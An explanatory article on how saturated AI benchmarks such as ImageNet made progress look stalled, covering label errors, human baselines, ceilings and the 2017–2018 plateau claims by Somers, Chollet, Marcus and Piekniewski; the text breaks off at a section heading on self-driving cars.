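# When saturated benchmarks made AI progress look stalled: ImageNet, SQuAD, GLUE and what harder tests showed

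## How a test score can stop rising while AI systems keep improving

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare artificial intelligence (AI) systems. The items may be photographs to name, passages with questions about them, or exam problems, and the score is usually the percentage that a system gets right. Benchmark scores are also the usual evidence of how fast the field is moving. Several times since 2017, scores on the best-known benchmarks have nearly stopped rising, and commentators have concluded that AI was slowing down or had stalled. Scores can level off because progress has slowed, but also because the test can no longer measure improvement, just as full marks on a primary-school arithmetic paper cannot show whether a pupil went on to learn calculus.

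Most of the systems in this history learn a task from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Researchers split the examples into a training set, from which the system learns, and a test set, kept back for scoring. In the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, the computer scientist Moritz Hardt explains that builders may do anything they like with the training set, and the test set is used to rank the results. The best result published up to a given date is the state of the art, and a benchmark's curve is the state of the art plotted over time. Like a world record in sport, it can rise or stay level but never fall, and it also stays level in a year when nobody competes.

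People read a lot into these curves for a historical reason. *State-of-the-Art* (Campolo, 2025) recounts how shared tests took hold in speech recognition during the 1970s and 1980s, after a prominent research executive at Bell Labs had accused the field of glamour and deceit and discouraged its funders. Shared tests gave those funders scores that went up. When rising scores are offered as proof of progress, people are likely to count flat scores against the field.

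A score of 90% depends on the test as well as the system, though. Hardt points out that an image system that beats another on one dataset will usually beat it on others too, but the percentages change, even between similar datasets.

### Human baselines and ceilings

Test makers often publish a human baseline for comparison, which is the score that particular people got under particular conditions. Headlines shorten this to "human level" and omit the conditions, which can make a large difference. In *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), 153 people answered questions about pictures. The study varied how long the picture stayed on the screen and whether the question came before it. People who saw the picture for 80 milliseconds and only then read the question got 66.9% right, while people who read the question first and looked for as long as they liked got 81.0%. Of 20 AI models given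 the same items, 13 beat the first group and only 6 beat the second. Most test makers leave such details out. Of 101 reports introducing benchmarks of this kind, 52 gave no human baseline, and only one stated a time limit for its human participants.

A human baseline is not an upper limit either, so a system that has just passed "human level" may still have plenty of room to improve. Each of the 20 models correctly answered at least 32 of the 960 items that most people missed even in the easiest condition.

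A benchmark's ceiling, the highest score it allows in practice, is often below 100% because some of the official answers are wrong. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a set of school arithmetic problems. The problem describes 28 cookies divided equally among 14 bags, also mentions 86 candies, and asks how many bags of cookies there are. The official answer is 2, but the question gives the number as 14. Another problem begins with ten cattle stalls and has twenty by the end, so it has no right answer. If 50 questions in a test of 1,000 have flaws like these, a system that reasons perfectly will score about 95%.

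Such label errors are common. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) estimates that they make up at least 3.3% of items on average across ten widely used test sets. Software first flagged items whose labels looked doubtful. Five paid workers then checked each flagged item, or each one in a sample for the largest sets, and the item counted as an error if fewer than three of them agreed with the official label. In ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, this process confirmed 2,916 errors among 50,000 images, or nearly 6%. In 597 of the 2,916, most workers saw both the official object and another that the software had proposed, so a system could lose the point for giving the second correct answer.

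New benchmarks can also inherit errors from older ones. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) traced wrong answers in newer benchmarks back to older ones whose questions had been reused.

A system can score above the ceiling by reproducing the mistakes in the answer key, and Northcutt and colleagues found that larger models did this more than smaller ones. A score can also level off below the ceiling. Vendrow and colleagues describe how scores on a language benchmark typically climb and then level off at around 90 to 95%, after which researchers attribute the remaining errors to bad labels and move on. When Vendrow and colleagues cleaned up parts of fifteen such benchmarks, they found that bad labels accounted for more than half of the models' failures on most of them, but the rest were real mistakes by the models. For example, one question described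 someone who stirred coffee with a pen, which was a bad idea because "it" got full of ink, and most of the models tested in early 2025 misidentified what "it" referred to.

Headroom is the distance between the current best score and the ceiling. A benchmark is saturated when so little headroom is left that its scores no longer separate the best systems.

### Three causes of a flat curve

In *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*, Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022) distinguish three reasons why the top score on a benchmark stops rising. The technology may have stalled, so that researchers keep trying but their methods get no better at the task. Researchers may have lost interest and stopped trying to beat the record. Or the benchmark may be saturated, meaning that scores have reached the ceiling and even a much better system could not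 set a clearly higher record. Only the first is a slowdown in AI, and it may be confined to that one task.

All three causes produce a rise followed by a level line, so the curve alone is not enough to distinguish them. The height of the line is of limited help, because few benchmarks have a measured ceiling. A line at 88% could be the limit of a badly labelled test or a real obstacle on a well labelled one. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) rated 29 of 60 language benchmarks as highly saturated and wrote that a stall and a ceiling are often hard to distinguish. The causes also overlap, because when researchers leave a test that looks solved, nobody finds out whether it was.

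How often do curves go flat? Ott and colleagues gathered results for 3,765 benchmarks in computer vision and language processing from Papers With Code, a public website that collected published scores. Only 1,935 of these had results from three or more dates, so fading interest (or interest that never arrived) is no rarity. To study the shapes of the curves they kept those with at least five entries spread over at least a year. That left 1,079 curves from 654 benchmarks, some benchmarks having several scoring rules and so several curves. A clustering program sorted them into three groups:

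| Shape of the curve | Number of curves |
|---|---|
| Continuous growth | 460 |
| Early rise, then little or no further gain | 378 |
| Flat or nearly flat, then a sharp rise | 241 |

The program grouped curves by shape, not by cause, so the 378 that rose and then levelled off could include both a score stuck at 60% and one stuck at 98%. The 241 late risers are more relevant to claims of a plateau, because anyone who wrote about one of those benchmarks during its flat stretch had much the same evidence as someone looking at a curve that would stay flat for good. Ott and colleagues estimated that the website held only about a third of the record-setting results in the literature, so some of the flat stretches behind all these counts may just be gaps in the data.

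### The same progress on two tests

An example with invented numbers shows how the ceiling does its work. Suppose that a single number, ability, describes how good the best AI system is, and that it rises by exactly one unit every year. Suppose also that each test has a difficulty on the same scale, that 5% of its items are broken, and that the score follows this formula:

score = 95% / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

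Here e is the constant, about 2.718. When ability equals difficulty, the denominator is 2 and the score is 47.5%, half the ceiling. A system whose ability is far below the test's difficulty scores close to zero, and as ability rises far above the difficulty, the score approaches 95% without reaching it. The table shows the same system's scores over five years on an easy test (difficulty 0) and a hard test (difficulty 4).

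| Year | Ability | Easy test | Gain in points | Hard test | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 25.5% | | 0.6% | |
| 1 | 0 | 47.5% | 22.0 | 1.7% | 1.1 |
| 2 | 1 | 69.5% | 22.0 | 4.5% | 2.8 |
| 3 | 2 | 83.7% | 14.2 | 11.3% | 6.8 |
| 4 | 3 | 90.5% | 6.8 | 25.5% | 14.2 |
| 5 | 4 | 93.3% | 2.8 | 47.5% | 22.0 |

Although the systems improve at a constant pace, someone who follows only the easy test sees yearly gains shrink from 22 points to 3 and may well report that AI progress is slowing. If the test has just 250 questions, the last gain is hardly bigger than the variation in scores due to which questions were chosen. Anyone who starts watching the hard test in year 3 sees scores of 11%, then 25%, then 47%, and wrongly reports that progress is speeding up.

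Suppose instead that ability had stuck at 3 in year 4. In year 5, the easy test score would be 90.5%, compared with 93.3% under steady progress, a difference that is easy to miss. The hard test score would be 25.5% instead of 47.5%. Harder tests are therefore worth checking when someone claims a stall, because their scores differ more between a stall and steady progress.

How large a gain looks also depends on the ceiling it is measured against. Between years 4 and 5, the easy-test score rose from 4.5 to 1.7 points below the ceiling, so the system eliminated more than three-fifths of its remaining avoidable errors. Someone who assumed a ceiling of 100% would see errors fall from 9.5% to 6.7%, a cut of less than a third.

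The formula is an assumption, but it has a basis in item response theory, which exam designers use to estimate candidates' ability and questions' difficulty together. Land and Bikel apply a fuller version to single questions, with a lower limit for lucky guesses, an upper limit for questions that even very strong models "fail", and a slope for how sharply a question separates weak models from strong ones. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) fitted a simple version, with a ceiling of 100%, to 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Because the benchmarks overlap in the models they cover, the researchers could put all the models and benchmarks on one scale. They found that the ability of the leading models had risen roughly in a straight line over time, although their formula doesn't include dates.

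They acknowledge that no single number captures what a model can do. Anthropic's Claude models, for example, did better on a programming benchmark than the formula predicted and worse on one that involved images. Progress in the invented example is "steady" only in units of ability, each of which multiplies the odds of answering a sound question correctly by 2.718. It may not be steady in usefulness, or in anything else that people care about. The example shows that a curve can flatten without progress slowing, but evidence from outside the saturated test is needed to tell whether that happened in a given year.

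Models with the same score on an easy test can still differ in ability, and their written solutions can show the difference. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) describes an experiment on easy questions, which the three best models of the previous half-year had all answered correctly. The experimenters took newer models' correct answers to these questions and had another language model compare the written solutions in pairs. They used the comparisons to predict how the newer models would do on harder questions, with about one-fifth the error of predictions based on scores alone. The method was less reliable in mathematics and science, where it did no better than scores alone in four of the ten half-year periods tested.

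A harder test can also show that earlier scores overstated what AI systems could do. Ott and colleagues note that language systems often reached above-human scores by picking up on quirks of a particular benchmark, which did not help them on other data. In such cases, part of the rise before the plateau did not reflect real improvement. However, a harder test may measure a somewhat different skill from the one it replaces, so a low score on it does not by itself prove that the earlier gains were not real.

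Understanding each episode since 2010 therefore requires knowing how the scores changed, what people concluded from them and on what evidence, and what harder tests showed about the same years.

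## ImageNet from 2010 to 2017: image recognition passes the human estimate

The ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge was a yearly contest, held from 2010 to 2017, in which research teams competed to build the program that best recognised objects in photographs. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014), the organisers' account of its first five years, calls it the standard benchmark for large-scale object recognition. The contest drew on ImageNet, a collection of about 14 million photographs from the web, sorted into nearly 22,000 categories named by nouns. The main task, classification, used 1,000 of these categories, or classes, including strawberries, container ships and, from 2012, 120 breeds of dog.

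From 2012, entrants received about 1.28 million labelled photographs for training and a validation set of 50,000 more for checking their progress. Their official score depended on another 100,000 photographs whose labels the organisers kept secret. Some of the classes changed in 2011 and again in 2012. According to the rules in ImageNet (2017), the classification data stayed the same after that, so scores from 2012 onwards are directly comparable.

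Paid online workers labelled the photographs. They were shown the definition of one class and a batch of candidate photographs, and marked the ones that contained an example of that class. They weren't asked to list the other objects, because doing so for more than a million images would have cost too much. Each photograph therefore has a single official label, even if it shows several things. If a photograph labelled "strawberry" also contains an apple, a program cannot determine which of the two the label names.

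For this reason the organisers let each program make five guesses per photograph, and counted an error only if all five were wrong. The top-5 error is the percentage of test photographs with such an error. At first the organisers also calculated the top-1 error, which counts only the first guess, and a third measure that penalised mistaking a dog for a ship more than mistaking one dog breed for another. All three measures ranked the entries in the same order, so from 2012 the organisers used only the top-5 error.

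### The winning systems

The table lists the best classification result each year among entries that used only the training data provided.

| Year | Winner | Main technical idea | Top-5 error | Fall in points | Share of previous error removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC | Hand-designed image features and a linear classifier | 28.2% | | |
| 2011 | XRCE (Xerox) | Richer hand-designed features, compressed | 25.8% | 2.4 | 9% |
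| 2012 | AlexNet | Deep convolutional network | 16.42% | 9.4 | 36% |
| 2013 | Clarifai | Several convolutional networks averaged | 11.74% | 4.7 | 29% |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet | Deeper network with filters of several sizes | 6.66% | 5.1 | 43% |
| 2015 | ResNet (Microsoft) | Residual network of more than 100 layers | 3.57% | 3.1 | 46% |
| 2016 | Trimps-Soushen | Combination of known network types | 2.99% | 0.6 | 16% |
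| 2017 | SENet | Squeeze-and-excitation network | 2.25% | 0.7 | 25% |

The winners of 2010 and 2011 worked in two stages. Routines designed by hand turned small patches of the image into numbers that described edges and textures, and a fairly simple classifier then learned which numbers went with which class. AlexNet, built by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton at the University of Toronto, learned directly from the pixels. It was a convolutional neural network, which passes an image through layers of small filters that slide across the whole picture. Training adjusted the network's 60 million numbers, including the values in its filters. The Toronto team trained it on graphics processors and used dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training to stop it from memorising the examples. The 2012 runner-up used the older approach and had an error of 26.2%,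 no better than the 2011 winner's. A year later the vast majority of entries used convolutional networks.

Much of the improvement over the next few years came from adding layers. VGG, the Oxford entry that finished second in 2014 with a 7.3% error rate, had up to 19. GoogLeNet applied filters of different sizes in parallel and compressed the data between layers, which let Google's team make the network deeper and wider without much extra computation. Very deep networks were still hard to train. Residual networks made it practical to train more than 100 layers. Each block of layers computes only a correction, which the network adds to the block's input, so a block with little to contribute can leave its input almost unchanged.

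The 2016 winners, from a research institute of China's Ministry of Public Security, combined the predictions of several existing kinds of network. The 2017 winners, from the company Momenta and the University of Oxford, added a new component called the squeeze-and-excitation block. Each layer of a convolutional network produces many maps of the image, one per filter. The "squeeze" step averages each map to a single number. The "excitation" step feeds those numbers into a small network, which calculates a weight for each map so that the maps that matter most for that image count for more. These blocks add little computation and fit into existing networks.

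### Percentage points or share of the remaining error

Measured in percentage points, progress seems to have nearly stopped after 2015. The winning error fell by at least 3 points each year from 2012 to 2015, then by 0.6 points in 2016 and 0.7 in 2017. Before the 2017 results came out, the software company ScienceSoft (2017) wrote on its blog that the modest gain of 2016 might mean that development in image classification was "throttling down".

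But an error of 3.57% cannot fall by 4 points, and even a fall of 3 would have required a nearly perfect system. The last column of the table therefore divides each fall by the error that remained before it. By this measure, the 2016 winner eliminated 16% of the remaining errors and the 2017 winner 25%. The organisers used the same measure in the slides that announced the final results, *Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge (ILSVRC) 2017* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2017). The slides give the last two falls as 16.7% and 23.3%, slightly different from the table because they were calculated from rounded error rates.

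The late gains were also too large to be luck. Of the 100,000 test photographs, the 2016 winner got about 580 more right than the 2015 winner, and the 2017 winner got about 740 more right than the 2016 winner. Russakovsky and colleagues calculated that the random choice of test images would shift GoogLeNet's 6.66% error rate by only about a quarter of a percentage point either way, and this margin shrinks as the error rate falls. At least four teams in 2017 beat the 2016 winning score.

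Wrong labels complicate the comparison. Suppose that a fixed percentage of the test photographs, b, have labels that no amount of skill could match. If the error falls from e₁ to e₂, the share of avoidable error removed is

(e₁ − e₂) / (e₁ − b)

The share gets larger as b increases, so the shares in the table of winners, which assume that b is zero, are minimum estimates. Here is how they change if part of the error was unavoidable:

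| Unavoidable error (b) | Share removed in 2015 | In 2016 | In 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 46% | 16% | 25% |
| 0.33% | 49% | 18% | 28% |
| 1% | 55% | 23% | 37% |
| 2% | 66% | 37% | 75% |

In 2017 nobody knew which row was right. Russakovsky and colleagues had checked 1,500 test photographs and found 5 wrong labels, which gives the 0.33% in the second row. Later checks found far more errors, and Northcutt and colleagues confirmed that nearly 6% of the validation labels were wrong. These percentages can't go directly into the formula because five guesses often include both the official label and the correct one.

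Even so, under the formula's assumptions, progress was slower in 2016 than in 2015, whatever the number of bad labels. The 2016 gain would match the 2015 gain only if b were about 2.9%, but b can't be that high because the 2017 winner's total error was only 2.25%. The 2017 gain would match the 2015 gain if b were about 1.8%, which is possible.

The weakest assumption is that no person or system can match a wrong label. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, found that 3.8% of the validation photographs contain no object from any of the 1,000 classes. If the test photographs are similar, a system with an error of 2.25% must have given the official label for some of them even though it was wrong. It could have learned the labellers' habits from the training photographs, which went through the same labelling process. Some of the late gains may therefore have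 come from predicting labels better without recognising objects better, and both measures would count them as progress.

With that reservation, the share of remaining error removed is the fairer measure of how fast the methods were improving, because it does not automatically shrink as scores approach the ceiling. Percentage points are better for practical questions, such as how many more photographs out of 1,000 a program will name correctly (about six in 2016).

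The same contest had a harder task, object detection, which helps to settle whether the slowdown of 2016 was real. A program had to find every object from 200 classes in a picture and draw a box around each. The score, mean average precision, rewards finding objects and penalises false alarms. Park and colleagues give the winning scores as 23% in 2013, 44% in 2014, 62% in 2015, 66% in 2016 and 73% in 2017. Treating 100% as the ceiling, the winners closed 32% of the remaining gap in 2015, 11% in 2016 and 21% in 2017. (The organisers replaced part of the test set in 2017, so the last comparison is rough.) Detection scores were still far from the ceiling in 2016, yet progress slowed sharply that year and partly recovered the next, as it did in classification. The small gain of 2016 most likely reflected a real but brief slowdown, which looked like the start of a stall when measured in percentage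 points.

The recovery also came with less time and fewer entries. According to Park and colleagues' slides, the gap before the last contest was nine months instead of a year, and entries across all tasks fell from 172 to 115. Cost may have discouraged some academic teams. *Issue 43* (2017) of Import AI, a newsletter on AI research, quotes a researcher who had used up $5,000 of cloud computing credit in a week on four complete ImageNet training runs for one conference paper.

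### The human estimate of 5.1%

The usually quoted figure for human performance on ImageNet comes from Russakovsky and colleagues, who wanted a comparison for GoogLeNet's 2014 result. One of them, Andrej Karpathy of Stanford University, wrote a web page that showed a test photograph beside the list of 1,000 classes, with 13 sample pictures for each class. The person taking the test could scroll or search through the list and had to choose five classes.

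People without practice found this very hard, most often because they did not realise that the right class was on the list. In a 2014 blog post, *What I learned from competing against a ConvNet on ImageNet*, Karpathy says that colleagues in his laboratory had error rates of 13 to 15%. He decided to train himself and do the labelling.

The results for the two people whom the study describes as expert annotators were:

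| | First annotator | Second annotator |
|---|---|---|
| Practice images | 500 | 100 |
| Test images labelled | 1,500 | 258 |
| Annotator's top-5 error | 5.1% | 12.0% |
| GoogLeNet's error on the same images | 6.8% | 5.8% |

The 5.1% human error estimate comes from one person, after what Karpathy called "a lot of training" on the public version of the labelling page. Labelling took about a minute per image, and several minutes for some animals. The second annotator did worse than GoogLeNet, and almost half of that annotator's errors came from overlooking the right class on the list.

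People with less preparation do even worse. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* reports an informal trial in which five people scored between 74% and 89%, with a median of 81%. Computers were already beating that median, an error rate of 19%, in 2012.

The 5.1% error rate is not the limit of human ability either. Both annotators labelled 204 of the same images, and at least one of them was right on all but 5 (2.4%). Russakovsky and colleagues judged that two of those five had wrong official labels. Two practised people who could combine their answers perfectly would therefore have beaten every winner up to 2016, though a rate based on five images is very uncertain.

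The 5.1% is also a poor measure of eyesight. Confusions between similar kinds of animal or object, such as breeds of dog, made up 37% of the first annotator's errors but only 7% of GoogLeNet's. Another 24% of the annotator's errors came from not knowing that a class existed. GoogLeNet failed more often on small or thin objects, on photographs with colour filters, and on drawings, statues and soft toys, none of which gave the annotator much trouble. A program could therefore score better overall than the annotator by knowing more dog breeds, while still missing objects that people easily notice, such as a pair of sunglasses. Shankar and colleagues (2020) later made a broader comparison with five trained labellers over a year in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*.

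### Passing the estimate in 2015

Computers overtook people on ImageNet in 2015, two years earlier than many accounts say. In February of that year, researchers at Microsoft reported a top-5 error of 4.94% on the test set and described it as the first result to surpass human performance. Within days, a Google team reported 4.82%. Both results were outside the yearly contest. They were hardly distinguishable from the human annotator's error of 5.1%, which was measured on 1,500 images and so has a margin of about 1.1 points either way. The residual network that won the contest later in 2015 was clearly below this range, at 3.57%.

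Such scores became common in 2017, when 29 of the 38 competing teams got more than 95% of the test photographs right. The winner's error rate was less than half the human estimate. That was also the contest's last year, which probably explains why people connect the high scores with its end.

### Why the organisers stopped

Russakovsky and colleagues, who organised the challenge, concluded in 2014 that the data was "far from saturated". They took the best result from any entry for each class and found that 121 of the 1,000 classes had reached 100%, while the hardest was at 59%. Hooks, water bottles, velvet and restaurants were among the difficult classes. But Alex Berg, another organiser, said in 2017 that the organisers had tried to retire the classification task in 2014, and that companies that liked having a central benchmark, including Google and Facebook, had resisted.

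In April 2017, the New Scientist article *New computer vision challenge wants to teach robots to see in 3D* reported that the ImageNet contest would soon end. It explained that categorising images had been difficult seven years earlier and that computers were now great at it. A new contest on seeing in three dimensions was due to replace the ImageNet contest in 2018 but never took place.

The final workshop was on 26 July 2017 in Honolulu. In the programme, *Beyond ILSVRC* (2017), ImageNet asked speakers for their views on the remaining challenges, "from cognitive vision, to robot vision, and beyond". Fei-Fei Li, who had started ImageNet, gave the opening talk with Jia Deng, who had worked on it from the beginning. In their slides, *Where have we been?* (2017), they credited the eight years of contests with a tenfold cut in classification error and a threefold improvement in detection. They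 announced that Kaggle, a data-science competition website, would take over the classification, detection and video tasks. They explained that Kaggle had more than a million members and that wider access to data was vital to wider access to AI.

The slides contain no statement that progress had slowed or that the test could no longer measure it. The press had already suggested that the task had become too easy, which fits the scores, but the organisers gave a different reason for the move to Kaggle. Researchers kept publishing ImageNet scores after 2017, usually top-1 accuracy on the validation set, where the best systems still had more room to improve.

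For the next stage, Li and Deng wanted to go from naming objects to understanding scenes. They gave the example of a photograph in which a man stands on a weighing scale while someone behind him puts a foot on it and others watch and laugh. A recognition program might label the people and the scale correctly. To understand the picture, it would also have to work out that the man wants to know his weight, that the foot increases the reading, and that this is a prank. They presented Visual Genome, a dataset of 108,249 images with 4.2 million descriptions and 1.8 million questions and answers, as a step towards this. Their longer-term goal was to combine perception, understanding and action.

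Others expected a larger test of the same kind. The M Tank's *A Year in Computer Vision* (2017), a review of recent research, predicted that bigger datasets with more classes would soon provide new measures of progress. It pointed to work on an internal Google collection of 350 million images in 17,000 classes.

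## The claims of 2017 and 2018 that deep learning was levelling off

Deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, produced every ImageNet winner from 2012 onwards. By 2017 it had also produced the best-known advances in speech recognition, translation and game playing, so a limit to deep learning would have limited most of AI. Between September 2017 and May 2018, a journalist, a Google engineer, a psychologist and a computer-vision researcher each suggested that such a limit was near. Their claims differed in scope and relied on different evidence.

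### An old method that might be used up

James Somers, a writer and programmer, raised the possibility of a plateau in *Is AI Riding a One-Trick Pony?*, published in MIT Technology Review on 29 September 2017. He concluded that recent AI was mostly clever engineering around backpropagation, the method that trains almost all neural networks. When a network gets a training example wrong, the method works backwards from the output, layer by layer, to calculate how much each connection contributed to the error. It then adjusts every connection slightly to reduce the error. Geoffrey Hinton and two colleagues had described in 1986 how to train deep networks this way. Somers thought it was worth asking "whether we've wrung nearly all we can out of backprop". If so, he wrote, progress in AI might level off.

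Somers supported this with examples of how little the systems seemed to understand. One program correctly captioned a pile of doughnuts but described a girl brushing her teeth as a boy holding a baseball bat. Changing a single pixel could defeat an image recogniser. A network might need 40 million pictures of hot dogs to learn what a two-year-old learns from one. He cited no benchmark on which scores had stopped rising.

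The age of backpropagation is weak evidence that it was exhausted. By Somers's account, the method achieved little for 26 years, until faster computers made it powerful in 2012. An old idea had improved enormously without being replaced by a new one, and it might do so again. Somers's "if" also got less attention than the plateau. The article circulated under a title about why progress "could be plateauing", as in CSUN's *Progress in AI seems like it's accelerating* (2017).

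Some of the field's leaders were uneasy too. Hinton told Somers that most conferences consisted of "making minor variations" when researchers should be asking what was deficient in their methods. According to Synced's *Gary Marcus' Deep Learning Critique Triggers Backlash* (2018), Hinton, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, three of the pioneers of deep learning, agreed at a Montreal conference in October 2017 that research was no longer advancing rapidly.

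### Diminishing returns in vision and speech

François Chollet, the Google engineer who wrote Keras, a popular software library for building neural networks, said on 18 December 2017 that most of the problems deep learning had transformed, namely vision and speech, had entered "diminishing returns territory in 2016-2017". *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* (Marcus, 2018) opens with this statement, given without figures or the name of a test.

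The ImageNet results partly support him. The winners' gains in percentage points shrank after 2015, but by then little error remained to remove. Chollet himself distinguished the test from the task. In a 2016 Quora answer, which muratk5n (2016) reposted in *Deep Learning General AI*, he complained that people had wrongly declared computer vision solved once the ImageNet error dropped below 4%.

In 2018 Chollet made clear that by "returns" he meant returns on effort. The computer-vision researcher Filip Piekniewski (2018), in *AI winter – update*, quotes a tweet in which Chollet said that about a hundred times as many people were working on deep learning as in 2014, and that the rate of progress was "the slowest in 5 years". Taken literally, this means that progress per researcher had fallen more than a hundredfold. Chollet gave his impression of the rate without a measurement, so nobody could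 check whether he had allowed for tests on which scores had little room left to rise.

He also had a theoretical reason, independent of benchmark scores, to expect limits. cs-giung, in *The limitations of deep learning, and its future*, quotes his 2017 essays, which describe a neural network as a smooth geometric transformation that gradually bends and stretches its data into the required shape. He argued that most computer programs cannot be expressed in that form, so more layers and more training data could "only superficially palliate" some of the problems.

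### Marcus's wall

Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University who had founded a machine-learning company, published his critique of deep learning on 2 January 2018. He wrote that it "may well be approaching a wall", meaning an obstacle on the way to artificial general intelligence, or machines that handle unfamiliar problems as flexibly as people do. He did not predict that image or speech recognition would stop improving. He accepted that deep learning excelled at sorting things into a fixed set of categories, given plenty of data and test examples that closely resembled the training examples.

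Most of his ten concerns involve that last condition. He illustrated it with an experiment from 1997, in which he had trained small networks to reproduce a number written in binary. All the training examples were even. The networks learned to copy them, and could copy some even numbers outside the training set, but they failed on every odd number, although a person would have seen the rule at once. Given 15, for example, a network might return 14, because even numbers in binary always end in 0 and training had never required the last digit to be 1. Adding layers did not help.

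Marcus argued that the much larger networks of 2017 had the same weakness. A system that played the video game Breakout failed when researchers moved the paddle to a different height or put a wall in the middle of the screen. Image recognisers mistook a 3D-printed turtle for a rifle, and reading systems lost about half their accuracy on the SQuAD test when researchers inserted a misleading sentence. He also contrasted the networks' need for thousands or millions of examples with his own finding that seven-month-old babies could learn an abstract, language-like rule in two minutes.

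These results are better evidence of how capable networks were than of how fast they were improving. A network that fails when the paddle is moved has learned less than its game scores suggested, but it may still be improving quickly. To show a plateau, someone would have to repeat the same test over several years and find no improvement. Marcus came closest to this when he noted that researchers had first reported in 2013 that small, deliberate changes to an image could fool a network, and had still found no robust solution four years later. He also pointed out that many of the worries he had raised in a 2012 article remained valid.

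Replies came within days. On 4 January, Thomas Dietterich, a former chair of NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, complained on Twitter that Marcus "barely addresses the accomplishments of deep learning", such as translation. He also objected that Marcus had played down ImageNet, with its 1,000 categories, as a "very finite" world. The Next Web's *That's not how any of this works* reproduces the tweet. According to Synced, Dietterich argued that deep networks learn internal representations as well as links between inputs and outputs. A translation network, for example, converts a sentence into an internal representation and generates the translation from it. He said this worked better than anything from the older, rule-based approach to AI, which Marcus wanted to combine with deep learning.

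LeCun, then Facebook's director of AI research, wrote that Dietterich was "exactly right". He suggested that Marcus had confused deep learning with supervised learning, in which people label every training example, and said the number of valuable recommendations Marcus had made was "exactly zero". Some Reddit users complained that Marcus had ignored recent work on learning from few examples or none.

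Marcus answered his critics in another essay, *In defense of skepticism about deep learning*. His original paper already partly answers two of the complaints. It mentions translation in passing as one of deep learning's successes, and it discusses learning without labels, which Marcus thought useful but not enough to overcome the problems he had described. He later returned to the dispute in *Why Robot Brains Need Symbols*, where he called deep learning "a terrific tool for some kinds of problems" but no panacea.

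Marcus's main point concerned whether deep learning would reach general intelligence. Past successes at translation and image recognition could not settle that, so much of the exchange did not address it. Dietterich's remark about representations did, because if networks could form representations that carried over to unfamiliar cases, the limit Marcus described might not exist.

### Piekniewski's argument from computing power

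In the boldest forecast, *AI winter is well on its way* (28 May 2018), Piekniewski predicted another "AI winter", a period when disappointed investors and governments withdraw their money, as they had in earlier decades. The post drew nearly 250,000 views, and VentureBeat (2018) reprinted an edited version.

Of the four writers, only Piekniewski built a detailed argument on benchmark results. He used a chart from OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), an analysis that had come out 12 days earlier. OpenAI, an AI research company, had estimated how much computation went into training well-known systems and found that the largest training runs had grown more than 300,000-fold since 2012. Piekniewski thought that the chart, meant to show how well deep learning scaled, "indicates the exact opposite". His reasoning went as follows:

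1. AlexNet had about 60 million adjustable numbers in 2012. If deep learning scales well, a network a thousand times larger should be far more capable.
2. VGG and the residual networks used roughly ten times AlexNet's computation, and their ImageNet results then levelled off. Xception, a later Google network, used more and did only slightly better.
3. Image classification had therefore "pretty much saturated" at about 100 times AlexNet's computation.
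4. The largest runs on the chart trained systems to play games, where a simulator can generate unlimited data. Most real tasks have no such simulator.
5. Extra computation therefore brings little improvement unless researchers also redesign the network or obtain at least ten times more data.

OpenAI's estimates for the image networks are below, and it considered them accurate to within a factor of two or three. A petaflop/s-day is about 10²⁰ arithmetic operations.

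| Network | Training computation (petaflop/s-days) | Multiple of AlexNet |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 0.0058 | 1 |
| VGG | 0.098 to 0.12 | 17 to 21 |
| ResNet | 0.117 | 20 |
| Xception | 5.0 | about 860 |

The figure for Xception assumes 30 days of training on 60 processors. Chollet, who designed Xception, reported about three days for his ImageNet runs and over a month for runs on Google's much larger internal image collection. The ImageNet version therefore probably used about 86 times as much computation as AlexNet, close to Piekniewski's figure of 100.

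The chart plots computation against time and contains no accuracy scores. Piekniewski's evidence for the levelling-off came from ImageNet scores. Flat scores can show that extra computation had stopped helping only if a much better network could have scored much higher.

AlexNet's entry got about 16,400 of ImageNet's 100,000 test photographs wrong, so a hundredfold improvement would have meant about 164 errors. But the organisers' own spot check, which found fewer bad labels than later checks did, implied that about 330 of the official labels were wrong. A system could therefore have shown a hundredfold improvement only by reproducing many of the labellers' mistakes, and a thousandfold improvement would have allowed it only about 16 errors.

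Piekniewski himself called ImageNet "effectively solved", and even wrote that AlexNet had essentially solved it. If that were true, the small gains of later networks would reveal nothing about the value of more computation, because there would have been almost nothing left to gain. In fact AlexNet had left plenty of room. By 2015 the winning error had fallen by more than three-quarters, while the computation used to train a single network had grown about twentyfold. (The comparison is rough, because contest entries often averaged several networks and OpenAI counted only one.)

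This does not prove that computation caused the improvement, because the designs had also changed. Piekniewski could still be right that researchers had to "fiddle with specific architectures". But he cited no experiment that trained one design at many sizes. He asked whether an AlexNet a thousand times larger would be much better, and simply answered "Apparently not". OpenAI drew the opposite conclusion from its own chart, writing that in many areas more computation seemed to lead "predictably to better performance", but its post gave no accuracy scores either.

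His point about data is harder to dismiss. The contest's training photographs had not changed since 2012, and a larger network may well gain little from the same examples. But he went too far when he said that much larger datasets were available only in simulated games, since Google already had its internal image collection.

### Self-driving cars and the predicted winter

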